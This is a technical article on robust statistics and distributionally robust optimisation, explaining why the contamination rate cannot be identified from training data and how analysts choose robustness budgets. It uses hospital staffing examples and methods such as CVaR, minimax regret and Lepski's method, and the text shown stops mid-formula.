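# Choosing a robustness budget when the contamination rate cannot be estimated from training data

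## Contamination, worst-case loss and the robustness budget

Robust learning is the part of statistics and machine learning concerned with models that must keep working when some of the data are wrong or when conditions change after the model goes into use. Many of its methods require the user to set a robustness budget, a number that specifies how much bad or unfamiliar data to guard against. The user often cannot measure what this number should be.

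Suppose a hospital fits a staffing model to last year's admissions. Some share of next year's patients will be unlike anyone in the records, perhaps because of a new epidemic or because the hospital across town has closed. A robust method can allow for these patients, but the planner must first enter their share, which can't be estimated from last year's records because they contain no such patients. The software will run with 1% or 20%, and the two staffing plans may be very different.

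The usual description of such a mixture goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, who in 1964 wrote the distribution of the data as

(1 − ε\*)P + ε\*R.

Here P is the clean distribution, which produces the ordinary cases, R is an arbitrary, unknown distribution, and ε\* is the contamination rate, the true share of cases that come from R. At ε\* = 0.05, one patient in twenty comes, on average, from outside the familiar population. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, note that in Huber's original paper P was a normal distribution and the rate was a known constant. Analysts seldom know this much. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) treats both the rate and R as unknown and describes a common workaround. Huber's estimator of an average limits the influence of observations beyond a cutoff. Analysts usually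 set this cutoff at 1.345, without accounting for contamination, because the estimator is then 95% as efficient as the plain average on perfectly clean, normal data.

### Worst-case loss

A loss measures how bad a model's error is on one case, on a scale that somebody has to choose. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a missed fire costs the full value of the house and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the callout. With the same fires, the best alarm may be different for a house worth 10,000,000 kroner.

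Write ℓ(θ, z) for the loss of a model with settings θ on case z. Ordinary fitting, which goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the θ with the lowest average loss on the n training cases:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ).

ERM has no robustness budget. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) puts a whole set of distributions, the ambiguity set A, in place of the training data, and minimises the worst-case expected loss over that set:

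minimise over θ: max over Q in A of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)],

where E_Q is the average when the cases come from Q. One can picture an opponent who inspects the model and then picks the distribution in A on which it does worst; DRO looks for the model that such an opponent can hurt least.

Most ambiguity sets are balls, A = {Q : D(Q, P̂) ≤ r}, which contain every distribution within a distance r of the training distribution P̂. The radius r is then the robustness budget. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of stock ordering, where the ambiguity set instead held every demand distribution with a given mean and variance. Such a set always includes some wildly implausible distributions, however much data is collected. With a ball, the user can change the size of the set by changing r, and at r = 0 only P̂ remains and DRO reduces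 to ERM.

Huber's model supplies an ambiguity set of its own,

A_ε = {(1 − ε)P̂ + εR : R any distribution},

in which the budget ε is a share of the cases. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, build their method on a version of this set. The opponent's best move is to put the whole share ε on the costliest case available, so the worst-case loss is infinite if costs have no ceiling and nothing restricts R.

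Another kind of pessimism works only with the cases already in hand. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst given share of losses. Suppose the hospital overspent on ten days, by these amounts in thousands of euros:

1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9, 20.

The plain average is 5. The worst 20% of days are the 9 and the 20, so CVaR at 20% is 14.5. At 50% it is 8.2, and at 100% it falls back to 5. The definition in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023), rewritten for a worst share a, is

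CVaR = min over t of { t + (1/a) · E[max(ℓ − t, 0)] }.

With a = 0.2, the best t is 9. Only one day exceeds this, by 11, which averages 1.1 over the ten days. The total is again 9 + 1.1/0.2 = 14.5.

CVaR is also a form of DRO. As Chen and colleagues explain, it is the worst-case loss when an opponent may delete a fixed share of the distribution, and the opponent deletes the cases with the smallest losses. This matters for the hospital because, whereas Huber's opponent can add cases, a CVaR calculation on these ten numbers cannot include a day worse than 20, whatever share the planner picks. If next year's epidemic brings a day with a loss of 50, CVaR will have allowed for it only by chance.

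### Contamination before the fit and after it

Now suppose that the 20 is a clerk's typing error. Averaging the two worst days is then about the worst thing the planner could do, since one of the two numbers is the error. It is more sensible to leave out the two highest numbers, which gives an average of 2.6, or to use the median, which is 3. The median would not change if the clerk had typed 2,000 instead of 20, but the plain average would jump to 203 and CVaR at 20% to 1,004.5.

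Huber's formula fits contamination in both training and deployment. Training contamination is already in the data when the analyst fits the model, so the appropriate response is to discount suspicious observations. Deployment contamination appears only in the cases the model is later applied to, so the analyst has to hedge against things nobody has seen yet.

Blanchet and colleagues explain the contrast between robust statistics and distributionally robust optimization (DRO) by the order of events. In robust statistics, the field that deals with training contamination, the data are contaminated before the statistician chooses a model. The statistician can therefore be somewhat optimistic and minimize the loss over both the model and the possible clean versions of the data. One simple form of this problem yields the ordinary median. In DRO, the analyst chooses a model before the data distribution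 changes, so the analyst has to prepare for the worst case by minimizing the maximum loss over the possible changes.

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, describe the same split in terms of how each approach treats data points with large losses. DRO tends to emphasise these points, whereas robust statistics is designed to suppress them. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, call DRO with CVaR "the opposite of robust estimation" when the training data contain outliers.

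Some experimental evidence supports taking this seriously. *Contextures* (2025) compares two DRO methods with ERM on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants, with four groups by race and sex. The DRO methods had lower test accuracy than ERM both on average and on the worst group, where they are meant to improve it. *Contextures* attributes this to outliers, which nearly every real data set contains and which have high loss almost by definition. To test this explanation, the experimenters removed 1,000 suspected outliers in rounds, refitting with ERM and discarding the 200 cases with the highest loss each time. *Contextures* itself raises the objection that a case with a high loss need not be an error. It may belong to a small group on which the model performs badly, and deleting it would then remove evidence of the problem.

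An analyst cannot tell from the losses alone whether an outlier was planted or is a genuine rare case. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any assumption about the clean distribution, P. If P is known to have a particular shape, such as a bell curve, a point far out in the tail starts to look suspicious. More data cannot replace that assumption, because sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n while the effect of corruption typically remains.

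A data set can contain typing errors, and conditions can also change after it is collected. Methods that handle both problems need two budgets. *DORO* (2021) takes an outlier fraction and a minimal group size as inputs. It sets aside the cases with the highest losses as probable errors, then guards against high losses on the rest. On the ten days, setting aside the 20 and averaging the two worst of the remaining nine gives 7. Li and colleagues also use two budgets, a corrupted fraction of the training data and a radius for later shift. They prove that, under conditions on the loss and the spread of the data, the error in the worst-case loss grows no faster than the square root of the corrupted fraction. With both methods, the user has to find the two numbers.

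### The true rate and the chosen budget

The contamination rate ε\* is a fact about the world, while the robustness budget ε is a setting that somebody chooses. Chen and colleagues, who study deployment contamination, state that ε\* is not identifiable from training data alone, meaning that different values of ε\* are compatible with the same training data distribution. They therefore treat ε as a tunable level of protection.

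DRO's guarantees cover only distributions within the chosen budget. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows this for one common type of ball: for any fixed radius, the promised coverage holds for every distribution inside the ball. No theorem about the ball can establish whether the distribution of next year's patients will be inside it.

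If the budget is too small, the distribution the model is used on can lie outside the ambiguity set, and the guarantee then no longer holds. A small budget may also change nothing. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) reports an example from military planning in which every budget below 0.2 left the ranking of the plans unchanged, so the planners gained no robustness. Between 0.3 and 0.5, they gained 18 percentage points of robustness for 2–7% in extra cost. Above 0.5, each further gain cost sharply more.

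An excessive budget worsens performance by guarding against cases that never occur. In a stock-ordering experiment, Chen and colleagues found their method too conservative when they set a large ε and then tested it on clean data. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that an ambiguity set with a large radius may not reflect how the true distribution behaves, while a small radius leaves the decision sensitive to noise.

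The range of 0.3 to 0.5 in the military result comes from the costs and scenarios of one planning problem, so it is not a general recommendation. It shows where protection added little cost in that problem, and the planners would have found the same range whether the true contamination rate was 1% or 40%.

### Trying out budgets on held-back data

The standard way to choose any setting in machine learning is to try several and see which works. An analyst splits the data into a training set to fit the models, a validation set to choose between them, and a test set to measure how good the chosen one is. The analyst must not use the test set to make that choice. Among many mediocre models, one will look good on the validation data by luck, so the winner's validation score overstates how good it is. If the analyst then switches methods because of the test score, that score becomes biased in the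 same way. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* stresses that a dataset is a test set only if the analyst uses it as one. Choosing a budget by its test results, known as oracle selection, can show in hindsight how good a choice was possible, but nobody can do it in advance.

With limited data, analysts often use k-fold cross-validation. They split the data into k parts, called folds. For each candidate budget, they fit the model k times, each time leaving out one fold and measuring the loss on it, and average the k losses. They then choose the budget with the lowest average loss and refit the model on all the data. The textbook calls this procedure a fairly reliable heuristic, but one without theoretical guarantees.

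A cross-validation score estimates future loss when the held-back cases come from the same distribution as future cases. Deployment contamination breaks that condition, which makes cross-validation less reliable for choosing a robustness budget. If last year's records contain no epidemic patients, no random fold of them will either, so cross-validation will pick the budget that suits ordinary patients, which will often be small.

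Splitting the data by place, time or source partly fixes this. In the textbook's example, the analyst trains on earlier product reviews and validates on later ones. The validation data then differ from the training data in a real way, and the analyst picks the budget that performs best under that difference. This still assumes that deployment will bring a similar difference.

### Worst loss and worst regret

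An analyst who cannot put a probability on contamination can still list the possibilities and compare the costs. Suppose the hospital has two staffing plans, one made with a small robustness budget and one with a large budget, and these invented costs in thousands of euros:

| | No unfamiliar patients | Many unfamiliar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 10 | 100 |
| Large budget | 60 | 90 |

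The minimax loss rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s, is to choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. Here that is the large budget, with a worst-case loss of 90 compared with 100 for the small budget.

Leonard Savage suggested a different comparison in 1951. As *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) sets it out, the regret of a choice c in a state of the world s is

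L(c, s) − min over d of L(d, s),

the extra cost of c over the best choice for that state. The small budget has a regret of 0 without unfamiliar patients and 10 with many of them. The large budget has regrets of 50 and 0. Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, and that is the small budget. The large one would save 10 in a bad year and waste 50 in a good one.

Savage called the worst-case rule "ultrapessimistic". *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) quotes this with approval and adds that the choice between medical treatments under this rule can be unaffected by the trial data. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) gives a similar example from finance, in which someone following the worst-case rule never invests, even if they think the price is more likely to rise than fall.

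Regret is also awkward because the list of candidate budgets can affect which one wins. If the table had a third plan with costs of 200 and 20, that plan's largest regret would be 190, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But the best possible cost in the bad year would fall to 20, raising the largest regret to 80 for the small budget and 70 for the large one. The large budget would then win instead of the small one. Some decision theorists consider this sort of reversal disqualifying, but *Econometrics For Decision Making* does not treat it as a sound reason for giving up the rule.

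Someone with a credible probability for the bad year needs neither rule and can choose the plan with the lower expected loss. If only the two original plans are available, that is the small budget unless the probability exceeds five in six. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) grants that averaging in this way may be compelling when the prior probabilities are credible. Minimax rules are for people who have no such probabilities.

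They still need the list of states, and they ignore any possibility missing from it. In the investment example, the minimax-regret policy allowed for many possible price trends but assumed that the true one would not change. When *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* tested the policy on a trend that changed partway through, it had already settled on the earlier trend and failed to adapt.

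## Why training data do not reveal the contamination rate

If the hospital's unfamiliar patients arrive only next year, last year's records contain no information about their share. If some of them are already in the records, an analyst who knows something about ordinary patients can work out a minimum for their share, but not a maximum below 100%. Both results have short proofs.

### Contamination that arrives after training

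Suppose the training cases are n independent draws from the clean distribution P, and the fitted model later meets cases from (1 − ε\*)P + ε\*R. The rate ε\* appears only in the second distribution. The training sample therefore has the same distribution for every value of ε\*, so ε\* is not identifiable from it.

Now take any estimator ε̂, meaning any rule that turns the training data into a guess at the rate. It can be a formula, a neural network or a rule that partly relies on coin tosses. Its input has the same distribution whatever the rate is, so its output does too. The points 0 and 0.2 lie 0.2 apart, so the distances from any guess to the two of them add up to at least 0.2. Averaging over training samples gives

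E|ε̂ − 0| + E|ε̂ − 0.2| ≥ 0.2.

At least one of the two averages must be 0.1 or more, so the estimator has an expected error of at least 0.1 either when the true rate is 0 or when it is 0.2. Always answering 0.1, regardless of the data, gives an error of exactly 0.1 in both cases, and no rule has a smaller worst-case expected error. If the rate can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, then by the same argument the worst-case expected error is at least 0.5, which always answering 0.5 achieves.

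This argument does not depend on the sample size n. With ten million records, the hospital would learn a great deal about P, but the bound on the error in ε̂ would still be 0.1.

Confidence limits have the same problem. If an upper limit on ε\* must hold with 95% probability at every rate, it must equal 1 at least 95% of the time when the rate is 1. The training data have the same distribution at every rate, so the limit must equal 1 just as often when there will be no contamination. If a Bayesian planner's prior treats ε\* as independent of P, the training data will leave the planner's distribution for ε\* unchanged.

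The proof also covers cross-validation, including splits by place or time. The analyst computes every validation score from the training data, so the chosen budget has the same distribution whether ε\* is 0 or 0.2.

Knowing more about the contaminant doesn't help at this stage either. Even a planner who knew exactly what epidemic patients look like could not tell from last year's records how many will come. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that "strong additional assumptions" could make the rate identifiable, but any such assumption would have to tie the future rate to something in the training data.

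### Contamination already in the sample

Suppose the training data come from F = (1 − ε\*)P + ε\*R, and the sample is so large that the analyst knows F exactly. If the clean distribution P can be anything, the analyst can set both P and R equal to F. Then (1 − ε)F + εF = F for every ε from 0 to 1, so every rate fits the data perfectly. P and R can also differ. For example, the analyst could call the costliest 30% of patients contamination and the other 70% clean, or choose another cutoff, and the mixture would still be F.

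Usually the analyst knows something about clean data. Suppose P belongs to a known family of distributions P_θ, such as all normal distributions with variance 1 and an unknown mean θ. Call a rate feasible if some member of the family, mixed with some contaminant at that rate, gives F. Low rates can now be infeasible, because no member of the family fits the data well enough. High rates are another matter. If ε is feasible with P_θ and R, take any larger rate ε′ and let

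R′ = [εR + (ε′ − ε)P_θ] / ε′.

Then (1 − ε′)P_θ + ε′R′ = (1 − ε)P_θ + εR = F, so ε′ is feasible too. This only relabels some clean cases as contamination that happens to look clean. The feasible rates therefore run from some minimum up to 1. Patra and Sen (2012), in *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*, give the same construction for a clean distribution the analyst knows completely.

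To find the minimum, write f and p_θ for the densities of F and P_θ. After the analyst removes the clean part, f(x) − (1 − ε)p_θ(x) is left for the contaminant, and this cannot be negative. So 1 − ε cannot exceed the ratio f(x)/p_θ(x) anywhere that p_θ is positive. The tightest constraint comes from the lowest value of the ratio, or strictly from its essential infimum, which ignores exceptions that have probability zero. Choosing the θ that leaves the most room for clean data gives

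ε_min = 1 − max over θ: ess inf over x of f(x)/p_θ(x).

With no restriction on P the analyst can choose p = f, which makes the ratio 1 everywhere and ε_min = 0, as before.

Here is an example with numbers. Write N(m, v) for the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Suppose the data come from

0.9 · N(0, 1) + 0.1 · N(0, 4),

and the analyst knows only that clean data follow N(θ, 1) for some θ. At θ = 0 the density ratio is

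0.9 + 0.05 · exp(3x²/8),

which is lowest at x = 0, where it equals 0.95. Any other θ does worse. At x = θ the ratio is 0.9 · exp(−θ²/2) + 0.05 · exp(−θ²/8), which is below 0.95 unless θ is 0. So ε_min is 0.05. The true rate is 0.10, and even infinite data would show only that it is at least 0.05.

The missing half is contamination that looks exactly like clean data. N(0, 4) is an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and a distribution with the density

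[exp(−x²/8) − exp(−x²/2)] / √(2π),

which is zero at the centre and has two humps, near −1.9 and 1.9. Ten per cent contamination from a wide bell curve and 5% from the two-humped distribution therefore produce identical data.

How much goes missing depends on the contaminant. For normal distributions with the same centre, where the contaminant is the wider one, the result in Patra and Sen's paper reduces to

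ε_min = ε\* · (1 − σ_P/σ_R),

where σ_P and σ_R are the standard deviations of the clean data and the contaminant. With σ_P = 1 and a true rate of 0.10, a contaminant with a standard deviation of 10 gives a minimum of 0.09, while one with a standard deviation of 1.1 gives 0.009. Knowing less about clean data also lowers the minimum. If the analyst in the example doesn't know the variance of the clean data either, ε_min drops from 0.05 to about 0.026, since a clean distribution with a variance of about 1.06 can account for more of the spread.

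Even if the contamination rate ε\* were known, the clean distribution would remain uncertain. In *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data*, Liu and Gao (2018) hold ε\* fixed and move a small bump between the clean density and the contaminant's, scaling it so that the mixture stays the same and no estimator can tell the two versions apart. If nothing limits the contaminant's density at the point of interest, this ambiguity alone causes a squared error of order ε\*² in the estimated clean density there.

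### A lower bound on something else

Chen and colleagues define a number, ε_c, that an analyst can compute from training data alone and could easily mistake for an estimate of ε\*. Some versions of their method first fit a model distribution P_c to the training data and build the ambiguity set around it. The model rarely matches the training distribution perfectly, so they measure the mismatch as the smallest share of contamination that would turn the model into the training distribution. They calculate this after restricting both distributions to the bulk, a region chosen to hold most of the training data.

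Their Lemma D.1 gives a lower bound on ε_c. The analyst scores each case, for instance by its distance from the middle of the data, and uses a series of thresholds to draw nested regions, the largest of which is the bulk. If the training distribution consists of the model with weight 1 − ε_c plus something else, every region must contain at least 1 − ε_c times the share that the model puts there. So for each region

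ε_c ≥ 1 − (training share in the region) / (model share in the region),

with both shares taken within the bulk. If the model puts 60% of its cases in some inner region and the training data only 45%, then ε_c is at least 0.25.

In practice the analyst has only samples, so the lemma adds margins for sampling error. Let a_k be the share of m held-out training cases that fall in region k, and b_k the share of N simulated cases from the model, with region K as the bulk. Let γ be the largest share of the training distribution that can lie outside the bulk. With probability at least 1 − δ,

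ε_c ≥ 1 − (a_k + r)(b_K + s) / [(1 − γ)(b_k − s)],

where r = √(ln(4/δ)/2m) and s is the same expression with N in place of m. The analyst uses the region that gives the largest value, skips any with b_k no greater than s, and replaces a negative result by zero. With 1,000 training cases, 2,500 simulated ones and γ = δ = 0.05, the margins r and s are 0.047 and 0.030. For a region with a_k = 0.45 and b_k = 0.60, and with b_K = 0.97, the bound is then 0.08. Without the margins it would be 0.23. Chen and colleagues describe the bound as conservative by construction.

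This calculation measures model misfit and carries no information about ε\*. It uses only training cases and cases simulated from a model fitted to them, and the distribution of both is the same whatever the contamination rate at deployment. A perfect model gives an ε_c of 0 even if a fifth of next year's patients will be unlike anyone in the records, and a poor model can give 0.25 even if none will be.

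The misfit does matter for the total budget. In Chen and colleagues' guarantee, the budget needed inside the bulk is at most

ε_c + c − c·ε_c,

where c is the share of contaminated cases among the deployment cases that fall in the bulk. With ε_c = 0.08 and c = 0.2 this comes to 0.264. A planner who took 0.08 for the contamination rate and used it as the budget would cover less than a third of that. Lemma D.1 puts a floor under the total, but c remains unknown until deployment data arrive.

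### When deployment samples arrive

Once the hospital has seen some of next year's patients, it has data whose distribution depends on ε\*. Lemma D.3 in Chen and colleagues' paper covers this situation, which they include only for completeness. If the reference distribution has density p and the deployment distribution has density q, the smallest contamination share that turns the first into the second is

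1 − ess inf q(x)/p(x).

This is the ε_min formula with one fixed reference distribution in place of the family, and it equals the largest proportional fall in the share of any type of case. Suppose maternity patients make up 10% of ordinary admissions but 8% of next year's. Then at least 20% of next year's patients must come from outside the ordinary population, because otherwise the maternity share would be above 8%.

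The true rate may be higher than the formula gives. If none of the newcomers are maternity patients, a rate of 20% produces this fall from 10% to 8%. But if 5% of the newcomers are maternity patients, a true rate of 20% would lower the maternity share only to 9%, and the formula would give a rate of 10%, provided no other type of case has fallen by more.

If the analyst uses a fitted model as the reference, the result also includes that model's misfit. The analyst cannot put two raw samples into the formula either. Chen and colleagues point out that a finite sample gives positive probability to individual points that have zero probability under a continuous distribution, so the formal mismatch between the sample and the distribution is 1, however closely they agree.

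Statisticians call this problem mixture proportion estimation: estimating how much of a mixture comes from one component, using a sample from the mixture and another from that component. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, study it with a clean sample and an unlabelled sample that may be contaminated. They show that the rate is not identifiable even with unlimited data of both kinds, for the same relabelling reason as before. To make it identifiable, they require that the contaminant not be a mixture of the clean distribution and some other distribution. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) calls this condition irreducibility.

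An identity in Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, shows what the condition does. With p and r now standing for the densities of the clean distribution and the contaminant, and f for the mixture, it becomes

1 − ess inf f/p = ε\* · (1 − ess inf r/p).

The left side is what unlimited data can reveal. It equals ε\* only if ess inf r/p is zero, which means that somewhere in the clean distribution the contaminant is absent or vanishingly rare by comparison. A contaminant can produce many unusual values without meeting this condition. N(0, 4) often produces values that would be very unusual under N(0, 1), but its density at the centre is still half that of N(0, 1), so half of the contamination goes undetected. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives an example that meets the condition,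 in which two normal distributions have different means and the known one has at least as large a variance as the unknown one.

Zhu and colleagues also describe real problems in which irreducibility fails. For example, a radiation detector picks up gamma rays from both a source such as caesium-137 and the background. Physicists can measure the source's energy pattern in a laboratory, but the background's pattern varies from place to place. The background usually covers a wider range of energies, including the source's. Standard methods then attribute too much of the mixture to the known source and too little to the unknown background. In the hospital's case, this error would make the estimated contamination rate too low.

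Labels on some of the cases can correct the contamination estimate. Within a chosen region of the data, the method of Zhu and colleagues takes the highest probability that a case comes from the known component and multiplies it by the lowest ratio of the data's density to the known component's density. The product is the known component's true share. Suppose the hospital sees maternity admissions fall from 10% to 9%, checks the files and finds that eight in nine of these patients belong to the ordinary population. Then the ordinary population's share is 8/9 × 0.09/0.10 = 0.8, which gives the correct contamination rate of 0.2. If the hospital has only an upper bound on the fraction of these patients who belong to the ordinary population, the estimate can still be biased, but by no more than without the correction.

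### Why there is no matching upper limit

With finite samples, Blanchard and colleagues obtain their lower limit from a detector, which can be any classifier that flags suspicious cases. They prove that

ε\* ≥ 1 − (unflagged share of the mixture) / (unflagged share of clean cases).

If a detector leaves 95% of clean cases and 76% of next year's patients unflagged, the contamination rate is at least 1 − 0.76/0.95 = 20%. The formula also holds for a poor detector, but gives a lower limit. Allowing for sampling error turns this into a confidence limit that is valid for every clean distribution and every contaminant. With a suitable sequence of increasingly rich detectors, the limit converges to the minimal rate as both samples grow.

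An upper limit would be more useful for setting a robustness budget, since the guarantee can fail when the true rate exceeds the budget. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no non-trivial upper limit of this general kind exists, even under irreducibility, unless the data can take only a finite number of values. Otherwise, a contaminant can be so similar to clean data that a sample of a given size will not reveal it. They compare this to significance testing, where one can fail to find an effect but cannot prove that there is none.

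For each particular pair of distributions, the estimate eventually settles on the minimal rate, but without further assumptions nobody can say how many cases that will take. For any estimator and any fixed sample sizes, some pair of distributions makes the average error larger than a constant that doesn't shrink as the samples grow.

In some applications the lower limit is good enough. Patra and Sen consider a researcher who runs many statistical tests and wants to know what share of them have a real effect. The tests without an effect are the "clean" component, and their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true share is not identifiable, but the gap between it and the lower limit shrinks exponentially with the number of observations per test. With an effect of half a standard deviation and 50 observations per test, a true share of 10% would give a lower limit of 9.98%.

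### Restrictions and past environments

An analyst can also learn more from contaminated data by assuming more about the contaminant. In the worked example, requiring both components to be normal rules out the two-humped alternative, and Patra and Sen note that the rate is then identifiable. *Parameter recovery in two-component contamination mixtures* (2016) proves a similar result when the clean density is known and the contaminant is a shifted copy of it. *Two-component Mixture Model in the Presence of Covariates* (2018) lets the rate vary with the characteristics of each case, and finds that the rate is then identifiable in many reasonable models, provided the analyst specifies the model correctly. A planner would need good reasons for such assumptions. For example, the distribution of costs in a future epidemic is unlikely to be a shifted copy of last year's.

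Past environments can provide an upper limit on the contamination rate. Suppose the hospital has counted the share of unfamiliar patients in each of the past ten years, and that these years and the next are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Next year's share then has at least a 10 in 11 chance, about 91%, of being no higher than the largest past share. The impossibility proof for deployment contamination does not apply here, because the planner has assumed that next year's rate comes from the same source as the earlier ones. That assumption is wrong if the hospital across town closes for the first time next year. The ten counts also have to be reliable, and if they come from density ratios, each may be too low.

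In two of their experiments, Chen and colleagues use past variation less formally, choosing the budget by how well it performs on particular regions or groups in their existing data. This similarly relies on the future resembling the past, and it does not produce an estimate of ε\*.

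## Estimating an average when the share of outliers is unknown

An analyst can sometimes do without the contamination rate. The best-understood case is estimating the mean of normally distributed data when some of the training data is contaminated. An analyst who doesn't know the rate can estimate this mean almost as accurately as one who does, but needs a much wider confidence interval. Neither result helps predict the makeup of future data.

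### The benchmark with a known rate

Suppose each of n cases has d measurements. In clean cases these are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1 and unknown means, which together form the vector θ. A share ε\* of the cases is contaminated. An analyst who knows ε\* can estimate θ with an error of order

√(d/n) + ε\*,

where the error is the distance between the estimate and θ, and "of order" means up to a constant factor. No method has a worst-case error of a smaller order. The first term is sampling error, and the second is the effect of contamination.

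With one measurement per case, the median achieves this benchmark. Contamination does the most damage when all the outliers lie far out on one side. At a rate of 5%, this moves the median by about 0.066, whether n is a thousand or a billion. The median needs no robustness budget, so not knowing the rate does no harm here.

Outliers are harder to handle when each case has many measurements. Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020), in *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, give an example in which all the contaminated cases sit at one point a distance √d from the true mean. Clean cases typically lie about as far from the mean, so no single outlier looks suspicious, but together the outliers shift the average by ε\*√d. With 100 measurements per case and 10% contamination, the shift is 1, which is ten times the second term of the benchmark.

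Dalalyan and Minasyan's method therefore handles the cases jointly. It starts from the point with the smallest total distance to all the cases. It then chooses weights for the cases so that the largest variance in any direction is as small as possible, takes the weighted average, and repeats. The robustness budget ε limits each weight to 1/(n(1 − ε)), so the method can discard at most a share ε of the cases. If the budget is too small, some outliers stay in. A larger budget allows the method to discard more good cases, and the error bound grows. With the right budget, the error is of order √(d/n) + ε\*√log(1/ε\*), slightly above the benchmark.

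### Lepski's method

To choose the budget, Dalalyan and Minasyan use a technique that Oleg Lepski published in the early 1990s for other estimation problems. It has four steps:

1. List candidate rates in a geometric grid, where each is a fixed fraction of the one before. Dalalyan and Minasyan's guarantee covers rates up to about 0.28, so with halving the grid runs 0.138, 0.069, 0.035 and so on. It ends at about the level where sampling error matters more than contamination.
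2. Compute one estimate for each candidate rate.
3. Draw a ball around each estimate. Its radius is the error bound that holds, with high probability, if the true rate is no higher than the candidate.
4. Start with the highest rate and move down for as long as all the balls so far share at least one point. Report the estimate for the lowest rate reached.

Here is an invented example with one measurement, where the balls are intervals:

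| Candidate rate | Estimate | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 10.10 | 0.40 | 9.70 to 10.50 |
| 0.08 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 9.80 to 10.20 |
| 0.04 | 10.25 | 0.10 | 10.15 to 10.35 |
| 0.02 | 10.45 | 0.05 | 10.40 to 10.50 |

The top three intervals overlap from 10.15 to 10.20. The last interval does not overlap the one for 0.08, so the method stops at 0.04 and reports 10.25.

Suppose the true rate is 0.08. The intervals for 0.16 and 0.08 then contain the true mean, but the one for 0.04 may not. The intervals for 0.04 and 0.08 still overlap, so 10.25 is at most 0.10 from a point they share. That point is at most 0.20 from the estimate for 0.08, which is at most 0.20 from the true mean. The total error is therefore at most 0.50.

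The same argument works in general. Every ball for a rate at or above the true one contains θ, so these balls share a point and the method cannot stop too early. If it continues to rates below the correct one, the reported ball is smaller but still intersects the ball for the correct rate. The error is then at most the smaller radius plus twice the correct radius, and so at most three times the correct radius. Not knowing the rate therefore multiplies the risk bound by 3, apart from small adjustments for the grid. Dalalyan and Minasyan's estimator also loses the property that its error matches the plain average's, including the constant, when there is very little contamination.

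The rate at which the method stops is not an estimate of ε\*. If the contaminated cases look clean, all the balls may overlap, and the method will then go down to the lowest rate on the grid. The estimate of the average is still accurate, because such cases do little harm.

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, show that the idea works for any estimator with a known error bound that grows with the assumed rate. They reduce the factor to 2 by reporting any point that the overlapping balls share, instead of the centre of the last one. This point and θ both lie in the ball for the correct rate, so they are at most twice its radius apart. They also prove that no rule using only the estimates and their radii can guarantee a smaller factor. Finding a shared point can be hard in complicated spaces, so they offer a version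 that only compares pairs of balls and has a factor of 3.

These factors are guarantees against the worst contaminant, and the budget may hardly matter with milder contaminants. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) reports simulations in which 20% of the data were corrupt and the assumed rate ranged from 1% to 46%. For most of the estimators that take a rate as input, the error barely changed across that range. One of them removes fewer points per round when the assumed rate is low, but compensates by running more rounds. Another estimator, PGD, did just as well when the assumed rate was 20% or more, but did worse when it was lower.

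### Two unknowns at once

Lepski's method requires the candidates to be in a single order, from safest to riskiest. When two quantities are unknown, such an order may not exist, and it can then be impossible to get even a good estimate.

Jain and colleagues give an example in which the clean data need not be normal and the analyst knows neither the contamination rate ε\* nor the variance σ² of the clean data. An analyst who knew either one could achieve an error of order σ√ε\*. Suppose that 90% of the values are 0 and 10% are 10. If all the data are clean, the mean is 1, and the target error is zero because ε\* is zero. If the tens are contamination, the mean is 0, and the target error is zero because σ is zero. No estimate can equal both 1 and 0, however much data the analyst has.

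Liu and Gao found the same problem in density estimation, where the goal is to estimate the height of the clean density at one point. The analyst must choose how wide a neighbourhood of the point to average over, and the best width depends on how smooth the density is. With an arbitrary contaminant, if only the contamination rate or only the smoothness is unknown, the error rises by just a logarithmic factor, but they prove that no estimator can adapt to both.

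### Why a margin of error costs more

Lepski's method does not provide a usable margin of error. The error is at most three times the radius for the true rate, but the analyst doesn't know which radius that is. The last ball can't serve as the margin either, because it may not contain the true mean. In the invented example, it runs from 10.15 to 10.35, while the true mean could be 9.80.

Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, ask how short an interval can be if it must contain the mean with, say, 95% probability whatever the contaminant and whatever the rate, up to a fixed cap. For one normal measurement with a standard deviation of 1 and a cap of 5%, the best possible length is of order

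1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε\*)),

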